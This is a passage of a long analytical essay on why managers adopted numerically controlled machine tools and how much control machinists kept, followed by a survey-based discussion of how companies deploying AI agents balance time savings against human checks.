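Smaller firms had no such customer to cover the cost. In 1958 an aircraft industry committee examined a programming system from Alwac that ran on smaller computers, and found that it had advantages for these firms. The committee considered asking the Air Force to fund Alwac but settled for a general appeal on behalf of small computers, and the Air Force did little. As late as 1971, a US government agency was told that 95% of small businesses owned no numerically controlled machine tools.

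Air Force funding largely explains why numerical control spread, whatever managers thought of machinists. It explains the failure of record-playback less well, because the machines that lost out in 1955 were tracer-controlled, and record-playback had already lost most of its backers by then.

### Evidence that managers wanted control

Noble's main evidence comes from people who had tried to sell record-playback. GE demonstrated it to toolmakers, aircraft companies and the Air Force, but sold only one complete system. One visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". Earl Troup, whose group linked GE's researchers with its sales staff, told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, the number of cuts and output. Numerical control gave managers that control, and Troup saw no reason they shouldn't have it. Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer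 who had worked on both systems, said managers liked numerical control because there was "no need to get your hands dirty, or argue".

John Dutcher, another GE engineer, remembered Bethlehem Steel asking for this directly. The company complained that the workers who ground its steel rolls would finish only a fixed number a day, perhaps eight, whatever their managers wanted. It asked for an automatic machine that would let managers set the output. Dutcher designed one, and said record-playback could not have done the same job. Here a buyer's wish to limit workers' discretion clearly influenced a vendor's design, although the machine was a grinder and not one of the two systems in dispute.

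Labour conflict gave managers a reason to care. In January 1946 a national strike closed every GE plant. Machinists led the union, and 15,000 of its members gathered at the gates in Schenectady. GE gave in two months later, but disputes over faster work and lower pay continued for years in the division where Holmes and Peaslee worked. Their team did not tell the union about the project, and Parsons also kept his plans from the union in his own factory.

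However, the strikes better explain why managers wanted automation than why they chose numerical control over record-playback. GE's managers encouraged the work on record-playback in the same year as the strike, which would be odd if they were determined to keep machinists from programming the machines.

The interviews are more specific, but GE's engineers were recalling events from some thirty years earlier. In the book, which words the visitor's remark slightly differently, Noble points out that it was partly a technical complaint, because the machine could copy only what a machinist could already do. GE's later magnetic-tape controls could still record a machinist's movements, but the company soon removed this feature from the manuals. The reason might be that managers disliked it, or simply that nobody used it.

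### Other reasons for the failure

GE's engineers also heard many technical objections to record-playback, unrelated to machinists' power. The system's motors and sensors introduced small errors during both recording and playback, and these added up. The engineers could not yet play a tape faster than they had recorded it. They demonstrated the system on a lathe with only two axes, which did not convince visitors that it could handle more. The system's 200 or so vacuum tubes also looked too delicate for a factory. Holmes believed he could have fixed many of these faults with more money, but GE had already spent a lot without winning orders and moved him to other work around 1950.

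GE also showed record-playback mostly to people who were unlikely to want it. It sold controls to toolmakers, who disliked innovations that made their existing designs obsolete, and avoided dealing directly with the factories that bought the finished machines. Harry Palmer, Holmes's manager, thought these factories would have wanted record-playback if they had known about it. Small workshops with good machinists and no computer were probably its natural customers, but they were never offered it, so its failure is weak evidence of what most buyers wanted.

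In his essay, Noble concedes that record-playback couldn't make the four- and five-axis parts the Air Force wanted. He also accepts that numerical control promised larger savings on templates and other special tooling, and on the wages of toolmakers, patternmakers and machinists. He says he emphasises control mainly because it is "the aspect most often left out of such stories". That is a good reason to write about it, but it doesn't show that control mattered more than performance or cost.

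Saving on skilled labour and controlling it are different aims. A manager who trusted the machinists might still choose numerical control to employ fewer of them. Noble resists treating control as just another way to make money, because raising output directly is different from raising it by weakening workers' resistance. He is right to separate control from profit, but most of his evidence fits either motive. A manager who complains that machinists work too slowly may care about authority, profit or both.

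Record-playback might have worked even for five-axis machining. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a milling machine with five-axis control, and Giddings and Lewis won the contract with a proposal based on record-playback. The tapes would have been recorded from a stylus following templates, so no machinist would have had to steer all five axes by hand. But the company switched to calculated tapes before the machine entered regular production, so nobody learned whether recorded tapes would have been good enough.

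The order of events is also somewhat unclear. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in Technology and Culture, reports that the historian Merritt Roe Smith admired the research in Noble's book but criticised its "inattention to basic chronology" and its neglect of economic explanations. Smith's criticism has some merit. Palmer told Noble that GE stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, once it had accepted a large order for numerical controls. Yet MIT did not demonstrate its machine until 1952, and the Air Force's large orders followed the change of specification in 1955. If GE had lost interest by 1950, technical faults and poor sales are more likely reasons than competition from numerical control.

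Gisholt's story has a similar problem. In the essay, Gisholt shelved its system after Giddings and Lewis, a major maker of numerically controlled machines, bought the company. The book describes a slower decline in which de Neergaard died, the industry fell into a slump, and a 1961 reorganisation of Gisholt's engineering department ended the project, about a year before the new owners replaced the management. Giddings and Lewis therefore did not end the project, though they may have had no reason to revive it.

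### Three parties with different motives

David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, wrote a harsh review in *Science*. According to *Technology and Culture*, he accused Noble of dogmatism and said the military and industry wanted different things. Noble describes the military, managers and engineers separately, but he concludes that their ideas converged. Treating the three groups separately is more useful, because each could have favoured numerical control for its own reasons.

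The Air Force mainly wanted performance. It needed wing panels and engine blades in shapes that were very hard to cut by hand, and programs that any contractor could run. It did not have to care who was in charge on the shop floor. One general welcomed APT in 1959 because it would "do away with the services of many technicians and machinists", but that was four years after the decisive orders.

The Air Force was also divided. Thomas Edwards, an engineer with long metalworking experience, monitored the MIT project for the Air Force. In 1951 he argued that recorded motion would usually be the cheaper way to control machine tools, because a shop could make the tape while cutting the first part and would not need a high-speed computer. He thought the digital method suited jobs with 100 or fewer commands a minute, whereas MIT's milling machine needed 15,000. Edwards convinced his immediate superior,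 who later recalled that senior officers thought they had already invested too much in MIT's approach to abandon it.

MIT's engineers were enthusiastic about computing, but few had worked with machine tools. Edwards complained that they were not comparing the two methods objectively. William Pease, who directed the project, responded by planning a study of where else manufacturers might use digital techniques, which suggests that he was looking for uses for a technology he already favoured. *The politics of programming*, a Rough Type blog essay retelling the story, also stresses the post-war excitement over digital computers. Some of the engineers had money at stake too. Pease was a vice president of Ultrasonic, a company that advertised for customers interested in numerical control, and other members of the laboratory later left to build control equipment for Giddings and Lewis.

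Of the three, it was mainly the large manufacturers who wanted to control machinists, and they were slow to act on that wish. Most American aircraft companies hesitated to buy numerical control until the Air Force offered to pay. In Britain, four companies developed such systems in the mid-1950s, but the expected market did not appear and they abandoned all their early projects. Hamilton blames cautious toolmakers and poor marketing, and argues that the social and political environment shaped the technology more than managers' desire to extend their control. British managers also faced strong unions, so some of them should have been eager customers if the prospect of controlling machinists had been enough to sell an expensive and unproven machine.

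### Who programmed the machines at Ford and General Motors

The motive is easier to see once companies had numerical control and had to decide who would write the programs. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor at Ford's tool and die shop in Dearborn, Michigan, thought the company's computer-based programming was needlessly slow. He spent a few hours teaching two machinists to program simple straight cuts with a calculator and a tape punch. The machinists and the programming office then each wrote programs for the same three typical parts. The machinists' method cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time.

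Ford let the machinists program all such work in the shop for about a year and a half. As contract negotiations approached, the union insisted that its members keep the job. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to return the work to the office. A few years later, Kuhn found a quick way to make tapes for curved parts by tracing a plaster cast with a measuring probe, but Ford stopped that too.

This is better evidence of a control motive than anything from GE's demonstrations, because both methods worked on the same machines and Ford gave up the cheaper one. However, the evidence comes mostly from Kuhn, who was bitter about the outcome. Ford may also have had a financial motive, fearing that accepting the union's claim to a growing kind of work would cost it money in the long run. The programmers also had an interest in defending the system Kuhn was bypassing, because they had spent years and a great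 deal of money on it.

General Motors chose record-playback instead of numerical control when it bought its first industrial robot, from a company called Unimation, in 1961. A worker guided the robot's arm through a task, such as spot welding, and the robot repeated the movements. Joseph Engelberger, who founded Unimation, had discussed numerical control with two MIT engineers in 1959 and concluded that it would be far too expensive and difficult for a robot. Noble reports that managers often worried that workers would program the robots to go slowly. But Engelberger taught workers to program them anyway, and urged engineers to stay away from the equipment.

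Ford kept programming in the office when it had another workable method, while General Motors accepted programming on the shop floor when the alternative was impractical. Two companies are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible. A buyer who wants control may choose the method that gives more of it when both methods work, even at some extra cost, but is less likely to give up a useful machine for it.

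Numerical control also did not have to exclude machinists. Bendix, a leading maker of the controls, had designed its early systems for the aircraft industry and sold few elsewhere. When it turned to ordinary metalworking firms in 1965, it put the project under F. P. Caruthers, an engineer who had long argued for operator control. The new system was simpler and cheaper, let the operator override every machine function, and sold well. Its success suggests many buyers did not object to giving machinists some control, although the lower price may have mattered more to them.

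By the 1980s small firms were buying numerical control in large numbers. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the field, argued that Noble's theory did not fit them. Over half of the businesses in the tool and die trade had fewer than ten employees. They bought numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and Kuttner had never seen a shop adopt it successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. (Whether machinists generally kept that role is a separate question.)

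Kuttner also claimed that about 90% of the machines were in such small shops. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book for the magazine, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines. Smaller plants had still raised their share from 22% in 1973 to about 40%. Most of their owners probably had little need to break a union's hold over production, so numerical control must have appealed to them for other reasons. But they were choosing decades after GE and Gisholt had given up on record-playback, so their choices don't show which system they would have preferred.

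## Did numerical control take decisions away from machinists?

Numerical control moved the planning of each cut to programmers in an office, but how much machine operators still decided varied from factory to factory. Many managers expected operators to decide very little. Earl Lundgren, a sociologist who studied seven factories in the American Midwest in the late 1960s, found that managers at all seven wanted to move as much planning as possible off the shop floor. At most of the factories, they thought a semi-skilled operator could run the new machines. Noble, who reports Lundgren's findings in his book, also visited factories and found that the work rarely went as managers had planned.

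### Correcting the tape

A tape contained instructions for cutting an ideal piece of metal with an ideal tool. But castings varied in size, cutters wore down, and metal sprang back when someone unclamped it, so operators had to keep measuring the part, adjusting the tool's position and changing the cutting speed. The programs also contained mistakes. According to Noble, the chance of an error in a new program was above 90% at General Electric's aircraft engine factory in Lynn, Massachusetts. A machine operator in New Hampshire told him that "all you can do automatically is produce scrap".

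John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill for Westinghouse in Pennsylvania, described two faulty tapes to his union's newspaper in 1967. One skipped from the 39th position to the 41st. The office would have needed about two hours to make a new tape, so he put in the missing step himself. The other made the machine move the table sideways while a two-inch drill was still deep in a hole. The machine threw the drill fifty feet across the shop and knocked off his helper's hat. After that Glavin made sure he could read the tapes, although the company said he didn't have to.

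Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the machines, then saw their mistake and upgraded the job. A crash could wreck expensive equipment, and only someone who understood the machine was likely to prevent it. TRW, Boeing and the toolmaker Warner and Swasey all raised the grade and pay of their operators. Other companies paid operators extra but left the official grade low, which Noble takes as a sign that they hoped to need less skill later.

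At its Lynn factory, GE put operators of numerically controlled lathes two pay grades below operators of ordinary lathes, although both groups often did the same work. New operators moved to better-paid jobs before they had learned the machines, which then stood idle or produced scrap. Frequent breakdowns and programmers who knew little about machining made this worse. The operators walked out in October 1964, and in early 1965 a strike closed the factory for 28 days. GE agreed to pay the higher grade only after the strike.

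However, higher pay for the operators' skill did not give them the right to change a program. An operator may need to know a great deal to catch someone else's mistakes and still have little say in how to make the part.

### The feed-rate dial

On most machines, operators still made one important decision, how fast the cutter moved through the metal. A dial called the feed override let them slow it down or speed it up without changing the tape. They needed the dial to deal with rough castings, worn tools and bad programs. It also let them limit their output, as machinists had done before automation.

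Supervisors at TRW's factory in Cleveland noticed that operators on every shift had set their dials to 80% of the programmed rate. Noble found the same setting at Cincinnati Milacron and a 70% setting at Brown and Sharpe, both machine tool makers. Managers responded by writing faster programs. TRW programmed its machines at 120% of the rate it wanted, so an operator who turned the dial to 80% cut at 0.8 × 1.2 = 96% of that rate. Brown and Sharpe used 130%, which gave 0.7 × 1.3 = 91%.

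The managers thus recovered most of the lost speed, but only as long as the operators kept turning the dials down. A newcomer who ran one of these programs at the full rate could have broken the cutter or spoiled the part, so the managers now depended more on the operators' judgement, which they had been trying to get round.

Some managers locked the dials instead, which ruined parts because operators could no longer correct for problems the programmer had not foreseen. Hamilton Standard, an aircraft parts maker in Connecticut, installed switches that disconnected the dial without alerting the operator. At Lynn, operators used a screwdriver to turn the face of the dial so that it showed 100% when the machine was running slower than that.

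It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was deliberate restriction of output. Worn tools and rough castings would call for different settings on different jobs, so a uniform 80% across a whole shop suggests that the operators had an agreement. But programmers may also have routinely set the pace too high. Noble acknowledges the difficulty, and his evidence on locked dials comes from what people in the factories told him, not production records. Operators clearly kept some control over the pace of work where managers had hoped to remove it.

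### The same machines in Lynn and Kongsberg

In the 1970s, manufacturers began to put a small computer in the machine's controls, which became known as computer numerical control. The computer stored the program, so someone at the machine could edit it without sending it back to the office for a new tape. In principle, operators could now take back much of the planning.

At its Lynn plant, GE let only supervisors and programmers edit the machines' programs, and the controls were often locked. According to Noble, managers feared losing control of the shop floor and upsetting their system of job grades, while programmers doubted that operators had the training. Because of this rule, if a faulty program stopped a machine in the evening, after the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stay idle all night.

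The state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had about as many employees as Lynn, used the same types of machine, and made similar products (aircraft parts and turbines) for a similar mix of military and commercial customers. Its operators routinely edited the programs. They changed the order of the cuts, added or removed steps, and sometimes restructured the whole program to make it safer, quicker or more convenient. When they finished a batch, they pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, which a programmer approved before it went into the factory's library.

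Kongsberg still had programmers, who dealt with customers and wrote most of the programs for very complex parts. But most of them had learned programming while working as operators, and every operator had some training in it. One programmer said he didn't mind operators changing his work, because "the operator knows best".

The difference began in 1971, when Norway's Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center to study new computer systems without the employers' involvement. The project produced textbooks for shop stewards and a new union post, the data shop steward, whose job was to examine any system that management planned to introduce. It also led to "data agreements" that gave the union a right to take part in decisions about technology. These were made between companies and their local unions, and between the national union and the employers' federation.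 Kongsberg was the first factory to try this.

Management and the union sometimes disagreed about the systems. The data shop steward at Kongsberg looked for features that could measure an individual's performance or restrict workers' freedom, and found them in every new system. The union assigned a second person to make sure the steward didn't become too close to management or too absorbed in the technology.

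The two factories used similar machines, so the technology cannot explain why only one let operators edit. Noble calls Kongsberg unusual even for Norway. The state owned the factory, it had a powerful union in a close-knit town, and laws encouraged workers to take part in decisions about their working conditions. Because the two factories differed in so many ways, nobody can separate the effect of the data agreements from the rest. The comparison shows that a factory could run these machines with operators in charge of editing, but not that Kongsberg made parts more cheaply.

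A strong union alone was probably not enough. Lynn's workers had won a month-long strike, but it was over pay grades, while the Norwegian union had studied the systems and bargained over how they would work. American unions sometimes did this too. In 1960 General Motors installed a numerically controlled drill at a car-body plant in Detroit and gave the programming to an engineer. The United Auto Workers objected, and in 1961 an arbitrator ruled that this simple programming, still done by hand, was part of the toolmakers' job. Noble reports that toolmakers then got back a considerable amount of work. At Ford a few years later, the same union failed to keep programming on the shop floor.

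After the early troubles at Lynn, GE also tried giving its operators more control through a Pilot Program that widened their responsibilities. It later ended the program and dispersed the participants through transfers and promotions. In his essay, Noble describes such an experiment, in which workers had no foreman, scheduled their own parts and received some training in programming. Morale improved, and absenteeism and scrap fell. The company said it stopped the experiment because paying the participants' bonus more widely would be too expensive. A union official who had taken part thought the real reason was that managers were losing control of the workforce.

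Kongsberg seems to have kept its arrangement, or returned to it. *Skilled hands are shaping the future of defence*, a recent recruitment page from the defence company that grew out of the factory, lists a trade whose members both program and operate computer-controlled mills and lathes.

### Were small shops the typical users?

Most of these disputes took place in large factories with unions. If most of the machines were in small workshops with no programming office or union, then Lynn was a poor guide to how numerical control affected machinists in general. B. Kuttner and James Fallows disagreed in The New York Review of Books about where the machines were. Kuttner said about 90% were in small job shops, which make small batches to order, whereas Fallows said 60% were in plants with more than 100 employees.

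Kuttner thought numerical control increased machinists' skill. In the small shops he knew, the machinists who had always cut the metal now also planned the cuts in the abstract. He agreed that aerospace companies had separated the two jobs, but he believed they owned fewer than 10% of the machines. He attributed his 90% figure to the toolmakers' trade association, and also cited census data showing that 90% of firms in the tool and die trade had fewer than 50 employees.

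In the survey Fallows cited, by the trade magazine *American Machinist*, larger plants had exactly the same share of numerically controlled machines as of all machine tools. If that is right, shops with fewer than 50 employees had at most 40% of the numerically controlled machines, less than half of what Kuttner claimed. Small firms can make up 90% of a trade and still own a minority of its machines, because each large plant has many more.

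The two sets of figures may partly measure different things. Fallows pointed out that a large plant can contain several job shops, which the survey would count as part of the plant. If the trade association counted these as job shops, its 90% could describe the kind of work the machines did rather than the size of the employer. The figure would then not support Kuttner's argument, which was about small businesses. Fallows had the better evidence on where the machines were, though he acknowledged that Kuttner's description might become more typical as prices fell and small shops bought more machines.

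Kuttner's description of small shops also had exceptions. *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, part of a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, includes case studies of seven New England workshops with 10 to 200 employees. Their owners bought numerical control partly because they struggled to hire qualified machinists, and partly to gain more control over costs and delivery times. They moved planning away from the machines, much as large companies did. Inexperienced workers generally liked the new equipment, but highly skilled machinists disliked it unless they were involved in programming.

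A few of the shops did let operators write or edit some programs. In a large aircraft factory that OTA also studied, programmers made most of the decisions, but operators still controlled the speed of the cut. OTA concluded that the technology did not require any particular way of organising the work. Because OTA had picked leading users of automation, its cases are better evidence of what was possible than of what was common.

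### Kelley's wider comparisons

Maryellen Kelley, a management researcher, compared case studies from several countries in a 1986 article in *Human Systems Management*. She found no overriding pattern of deskilling when companies automated machining, and little sign of a general rise in skill. The outcome depended on the type of equipment, the country's system of industrial relations, how the factory had organised work before, and whether the technology caused unexpected problems. The role of unexpected problems fits the experience of the American companies that upgraded their operators after things went wrong.

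Kelley also distinguished three approaches among managers. In the first, scientific management, planners decide and workers carry out instructions. The other two let workers participate, but one organizes the work around the technology and the other around the workers. In her view, the choice affected both how much skill the jobs required and how well a company could use the equipment's flexibility.

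Case studies cannot show which conditions matter most across an industry, because researchers often choose factories for being unusual. Kelley's next study, *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), used a 1986 and 1987 survey of production managers at a random sample of American manufacturing plants in 21 industries. The sample was drawn separately from different size groups so that small and large plants were both well represented. Her statistical model estimated how each characteristic of a plant changed the odds that it let shop-floor workers program the machines, with the other characteristics held constant.

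Plants with similar machines and customers could make different choices about who programmed, as Lynn and Kongsberg had. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to offer workers the most opportunity to program, whatever their technical and economic conditions. One likely reason is that a firm with a dozen employees has no separate programming department to protect. This pattern supports Kuttner's view of how small shops worked, though he was probably wrong about how many of the machines they had.

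*New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* is the best evidence because it covers more than a handful of factories and includes direct questions about programming. But it relies on managers' accounts, which may describe official policy more accurately than what happened at the machines. It also describes the late 1980s, when computer controls had made programming on the shop floor much easier than it was when GE and the Air Force first bought the machines.

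Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which strongly influenced the deskilling debate, argued that companies under capitalism use machinery to strip skill out of work. Other researchers became more optimistic about skill. *Automation and skill* (Adler, 1987) reviewed later research from several countries and concluded that automation usually worked best when it added to human skills instead of replacing them. *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (Adler, 1990) suggested that deskilling does happen, but as a local and temporary setback within a long rise in the skills that industry needs.

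That rise would not mean that workers make more of the decisions. Adler himself notes that many automated jobs combine long training with tedious work. Glavin needed more knowledge to run his boring mill than he had needed on older machines, but he used much of it to guard against someone else's decisions. A rise in skill is therefore compatible with Noble's claim that managers wanted to move authority off the shop floor.

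### How far the case applies to other technologies

Managers often wanted numerical control to take decisions away from machinists, but it often took away fewer than they wanted. This is good evidence that a buyer's aim does not determine how people will use a machine. However, several features of machine tools made it easier for operators to keep or regain control.

Designers let each factory choose whether to lock the dial and whether to allow editing. Noble found that General Numeric, a maker of computer controls, advertised programming at the machine to small workshops but told managers of large firms that they could lock the operator out. Vendors sold automation in general as a substitute for labour. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, another chapter of the 1984 report to Congress, quotes an advertisement for a lathe control "that thinks like a machinist". Vendors promised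 to replace skill, but each customer could decide how far to go. The design of a product may similarly reveal little about how much control people have in use if customers can configure it after buying it, as they can with many AI agents. Buyers would have less room to differ if a product had no such settings.

Mistakes in metal cutting also show up quickly. A part half a thousandth of an inch too large fails inspection, and a crash can wreck a machine in full view of the shop. Managers who had put unskilled people in charge soon saw the damage. In work where errors take months to appear, or affect mainly customers, a company could remove skilled people and not discover its mistake for a long time.

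The early history also depended heavily on one buyer, the Air Force. Because it was paying, aircraft companies could afford to experiment with centralised programming even when it wasted money. Companies that spend their own money might give up a costly arrangement sooner, or never try it. If they would never try it, the conflicts at Lynn and elsewhere are better evidence about subsidised factories than about buyers in general.

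Most importantly, numerical control left someone at the machine. The operator who loaded the metal could also turn down the dial, add a missing step or stop the cut, whether or not the company had planned for it. Managers who wanted fewer skilled workers still had to employ people who could interfere. If a buyer uses a new technology to remove the job, no worker is there to take those decisions back.

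## What do companies buying AI agents want, and what do they accept?

Companies that use AI agents mostly hope to save their employees' time, yet most also keep a person closely involved in the agent's work. The best evidence for both comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build such systems. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot.

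Respondents could give several reasons for building an agent. Of the 66 who answered, 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spent on a task. Only 12% wanted to reduce risk. But the agents worked in short stretches. Sixty respondents said how far their agent went alone, and in 68% of cases it took at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene. In 47% it took fewer than five. (A step might be one search or one request to another program.)

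Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of teams depended primarily on people to evaluate the agent's work. That is a little too strong, because only 31 respondents answered the question and they could choose several methods. The figure means that 23 teams used human evaluation, often alongside another method. About half had another AI model judge the output. Some of the human evaluation took place during development, so it wasn't a checkpoint in everyday use.

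The interviews give more detail on how people control the agents. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the order of the work in advance. One AI agent used in insurance looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each step on its own but can't change the plan. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates software failures and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to carry it out. Other teams had a second model score its confidence in each answer, sent the low-scoring answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. This is close to reviewing only the risky cases, the policy that earned the refund desk the most.

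These percentages are a poor guide to AI agents in general. Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through professional networks, events and an online course linked to the University of California, Berkeley. The interviews began with contacts at large technology companies, and most of the teams were in the Americas. Even in a random sample, 31 answers would leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The main results also exclude abandoned systems, and a company that was quietly letting an agent run unchecked might have declined an interview.

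Most respondents were engineers rather than people who approve budgets. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams served outside business customers, so their answers describe what vendors build at least as well as what buyers want. An engineer may know that an agent should save hours but not whether the customer plans to cut jobs as a result.

### Why companies can save hours and keep checks

Checking work usually takes less time than doing it. At the refund desk, reviewing every case takes employees 500 hours a month instead of 1,670. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed said that an agent that needs five minutes could still be more than ten times faster than a person given the same task, which leaves plenty of time for someone to read the result.

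Fewer hours also don't have to mean fewer employees. Several teams had built agents for understaffed workplaces, or for chores that took people away from their main job, such as nurses checking insurance details. A hospital may want those nurses to spend more time with patients. So an unknown number of the 72% who wanted to reduce task-hours had no plan to replace anyone.

The interviews support the view that people stay involved because agents are unreliable. Of 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, while 17% put compliance first and 3% governance. Software tests can catch many of a coding agent's mistakes within minutes. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when somebody loses money or a patient's approval is late, so it uses experts to catch mistakes. If teams generally reason this way, human checks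 should last longest in work where errors are slow to appear.

However, some teams capped their agents' steps to save time or money rather than for oversight. Pan and colleagues also found that prototypes and research systems ran longer without human involvement than systems in use, and they infer that teams reduce autonomy on the way to deployment. This is plausible, but they did not follow the same systems over time, so the most autonomous prototypes may never have reached customers.

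The data are also more than a year old. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, whose makers have since released much stronger replacements, and the typical agent may now run for longer. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could endure as a deliberate design principle even as agents improve. But if teams use experts because they lack good automatic tests, as the paper indicates, better tests would remove part of the need for experts.

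### How many executives expect AI to cut jobs?

Other surveys included direct questions about jobs, and their results differed widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of people at all levels of their organisations. Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises both buyers and vendors of technology, surveyed customer service leaders. Chief Executive magazine's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* draws on the publisher's own data. Tech.co's *Study* covers a survey by Mercer, a human-resources consultancy, and Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* covers one by EY-Parthenon, a strategy consultancy.

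| Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People at organisations that use AI, McKinsey survey, mid-2026 | AI contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year | 14% |
| The same people | AI will reduce the workforce over the next year | 39% |
| 321 customer service leaders, October 2025 | They have reduced staffing because of AI | 20% |
| Companies in the magazine's survey | They already use AI to reduce headcount | Nearly a third |
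| Chief executives in Mercer's survey | They are preparing to cut staff because of AI and automation | 99% |
| 1,200 chief executives in 21 countries, EY-Parthenon survey | AI will lead to less hiring | 20% |

Most of the spread in the survey results comes from differences in the questions. The Next Web describes the Mercer result more cautiously, as executives expecting at least some reduction within two years, which would include an executive who expects to lose one job out of ten thousand. Chief Executive found that 53% of companies planned to expand their workforce in 2026, but some of these may also have been using AI to cut particular jobs. EY-Parthenon asked about hiring, and its figure had fallen from 46% in 2024.

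Reports of actual workforce cuts are more useful than plans, and they give the lowest numbers. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had. The gap could have arisen because different people answered each year, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 respondents who took part in both years.

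About 80% of organisations in the McKinsey survey were pursuing efficiency with AI, for example by automating work to reduce costs, yet workforce cuts are uncommon. Companies may want cuts that they cannot yet make, or many may be using the saved time to do more work. Gartner's data on customer service leaders fits the second explanation better, since 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers.

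Even managers who want fewer employees may wait for people to leave. According to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*, 63% of service leaders were shrinking the front line through natural attrition, and 80% reported pressure from inside the company to change the workforce because of AI. Gartner (2026) later reported that 31% had made layoffs because of AI or planned to by March 2027. A company that waits for resignations can't choose when each post disappears, so it has less reason to rush to remove a particular human check than a company with a dismissal date.

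### The checks that buyers say they require

Buyers also say they want people to approve important actions. The software marketplace G2 interviewed 303 business professionals for *Bounded Autonomy*. 77% said that in sensitive work, such as decisions with legal or financial consequences, AI may assist but a human must approve. Another 17% allowed AI no autonomy in such work.

The interviewees were more relaxed about reviewing their work as a whole. Some 54% said the AI handles routine cases and people review the exceptions, while 39% had someone review every output or step. Many buyers will therefore accept an agent that finishes most cases alone, as long as it passes on the difficult ones. At the refund desk, a policy like this needed less than one full-time reviewer instead of three.

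G2 makes its money from software companies, and its report advises vendors selling to these buyers to build approval gates and review queues and to present oversight as a headline feature. That runs against the idea that buyers' wish to save on staff pushes vendors toward fewer checkpoints. A vendor that followed the advice would add an approve button to win the sale, but the buyer could still switch the button off afterwards.

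The figures call for some caution because the interviews lasted between 4 and 32 minutes and G2 used AI to sort the answers into categories. The report also gives the same figure two conflicting meanings. It tells vendors that "only 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised", but its detailed results use 42% for the share who thought autonomous agents were still years away from core workflows. The first claim is about what companies do now, while the second is about what they expect, and the two are nearly opposite. The broad preference for human approval is probably real, since other pollsters found it too, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

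Pan and colleagues' engineers were mostly worried about reliability, but G2's interviewees gave a different reason for the checks. Asked what limits AI's autonomy, 54% named risk and liability, 40% a mixture of risk and capability, and only 5% capability alone. The two concerns are related, because most of the liability that managers worry about would come from an agent's mistakes. Still, if liability matters in its own right, some buyers will keep the checks even when agents become more accurate.

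Zapier, which sells software that connects and automates other programs, commissioned a survey of 525 executives at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. *Enterprises boost AI agent spend but retain human checks* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that 84% said they would probably or certainly spend more on agents within a year, while most preferred to keep a human in the loop. Customer support was the most common use, at 49% of companies. So buyers are keeping human checks as they expand their use of agents, including in customer support, where executives most often talk about reducing staff.

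KPMG, which sells auditing and consulting, surveyed 130 business leaders at the end of 2025. It found that 60% did not let agents reach sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half kept a person involved when agents did high-risk work. 75% chose security, compliance and auditability as what they most needed before deploying an agent.

That last answer matters because it is closest to what a buyer might put in a contract. Auditability means that someone can later reconstruct what the agent did, and a vendor can provide it by keeping complete logs, without having a person approve anything. A shop that required an audit trail for every refund could meet that requirement with a fully autonomous agent. Security requirements can work similarly, since blocking an agent from the payroll system protects the payroll whether or not anyone is watching. A buyer who wants a person to approve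 actions has to ask for that specifically.

Tenders and security questionnaires would be better evidence of what buyers require than opinion surveys, because a vendor that fails them loses the sale. A manager can tell an interviewer that human approval is essential and then sign a contract that never mentions it. The pollsters asked people about their preferences and practices, so the results don't show how often those preferences become binding requirements. That is the second step from a buyer's wish to reduced oversight, and the one for which surveys provide the weakest evidence.

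Companies' practice seems to fall short of their stated preferences. Allwork.Space's *74% of Companies Expect AI Agents to Be a Part of Operations* (2026) reports on a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to be using agents by 2027, but only 21% had governance for them in place. Deloitte sells help with such governance, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Even so, if a company insists on human approval but has never written down who approves what, the approval may not happen.

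The companies that gain most from AI seem to be more careful about human review. McKinsey classed 6% of its respondents as high performers, meaning that they attributed at least 5% of their organisation's profit to AI and called its value significant. Tinkoff and colleagues found that these companies were more likely than others to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. They were also more than three times as likely to be using agents on a large scale in most departments. This doesn't show that checks cause success, because well-run companies may simply have both. But it does suggest that companies can use agents widely and still have clear rules for human review.

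### When human checks use up the promised saving

Buyers who accept human checks may still object to paying for them. Gartner's *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026), a note for heads of technology companies, warns that vendors who promised fully autonomous agents now risk losing customers. Buyers are comparing the effect of human oversight with the headcount cuts they expected.

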